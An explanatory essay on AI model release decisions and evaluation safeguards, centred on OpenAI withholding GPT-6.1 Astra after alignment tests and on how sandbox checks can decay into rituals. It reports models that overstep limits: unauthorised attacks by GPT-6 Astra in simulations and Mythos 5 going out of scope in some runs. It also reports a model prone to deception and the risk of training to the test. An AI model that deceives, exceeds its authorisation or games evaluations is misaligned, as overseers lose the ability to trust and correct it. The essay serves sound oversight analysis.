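In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which is useful to customers, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. It was also more prone to deception than earlier models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

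This is one of the clearest public cases in which test results changed a release decision. The decision also had commercial drawbacks for OpenAI, which announced it the day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The company had already paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

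Cancelling a release gives a company time to find the cause of a bad result, but also a strong incentive to improve the result without fixing the cause. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while working on the failings. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warns in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared "does not necessarily address the underlying issue". He wants evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. One way to get it is to hide some tests from the staff who train the model. OpenAI had only weeks for such work before it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

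Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects that a private company made it alone, when its competitors have every reason to take advantage of the delay. Outsiders also cannot judge how strict the standard was. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, told the Science Media Centre that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

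Withholding a new model also does not remove the risks of the old one. GPT-6 Astra was already public, so customers could still use it when version 6.1 was withheld. Jackson notes that, on the day of the announcement, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

*Beware delaying public deployment* raises a further objection in its title, and its subtitle adds the condition "unless you also delay development and internal deployment". A company that holds back a release can keep using the model and training better ones, while the public sees less of what the company has. The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument, because several happened in tests of models that were not yet public. Delaying public release is therefore most useful when the protections at earlier stages are sound. OpenAI's *Managing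 frontier AI risk* (2026) describes protections at three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further safeguards for public release.

### When a new check becomes a ritual

Every new rule is another procedure that testers may not follow in practice. A tester who has to confirm that the sandbox is sealed before each of 300 evaluations will find it sealed nearly every time. After a few months, they will be tempted to think "It normally works" and tick the box without looking. If they do, the report will contain a reassuring statement that nobody has checked, which is worse than admitting that the check wasn't done.

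If a minimum period starts with the first snapshot, a developer can evade it by submitting an unfinished model early and changing it during the wait. If the period starts with the final version, each small repair restarts the wait, so staff may hesitate to make them. annawang suggests that a "sufficiently similar" snapshot might count, but then somebody has to decide what is similar enough, probably close to the deadline.

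Verhagen and colleagues warn that in variable work, extra barriers tend to add complexity and may make safety worse. They also observe that one surgical team may use a checklist to prove compliance while another uses the same checklist to talk through the goals, risks and resources of the coming operation. An evaluation team will probably get more from its checklist by reading it aloud and asking what is different about this model than by collecting signatures.

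A more direct way to keep a check from becoming a ritual is to test it. Occasionally, before any model is in the sandbox, a colleague could deliberately leave a connection open to see whether the tester finds it. If testers find 20 such planted faults out of 20, they probably catch at least 86 per cent of faults of the same kind. If they miss three of the first five, the team has learned early that a signed check is weak evidence that the connections are closed. The team would also need to record each planted fault and remove it before the real runs, since a forgotten one would leave a connection open while a model is in the sandbox.

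### What evidence there is that these measures work

The best evidence comes from testing single measures in simulations. In Anthropic's replays of its own incidents, a well-timed reminder of the limits or permission to give up often stopped the harmful behaviour. Its experiment with 80 faulty training environments supports quality control in general, but does not show how much the April freeze helped. Measuring that would require training one model on the environments from before the freeze and another on the repaired set. Anthropic only suspects that its investment prevented worse incidents, and it has an obvious interest in thinking so.

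Health care provides evidence from real workplaces, but its lessons are hard to transfer. Verhagen and colleagues describe the Michigan Keystone project, which successfully reduced bloodstream infections from catheters. The project combined a checklist with supply carts, a shared sense of mission and more authority for nurses, and local teams had to adapt the checklist to their own routines. Its success therefore does not show that a checklist would work alone. There is even less evidence from real workplaces for Safety-II methods such as FRAM.

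A year without incidents after the new rules would also be weak evidence that they worked, because incidents were so rare in Anthropic's old runs. A difficult exercise that often provokes the behaviour would give an answer much sooner. Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs at AISI. AISI could repeat that exercise in a sealed copy of the environment, with clearer limits as the only change. If the limits made no difference, 13 runs in a row without an out-of-scope attempt would happen less than one time in 20.
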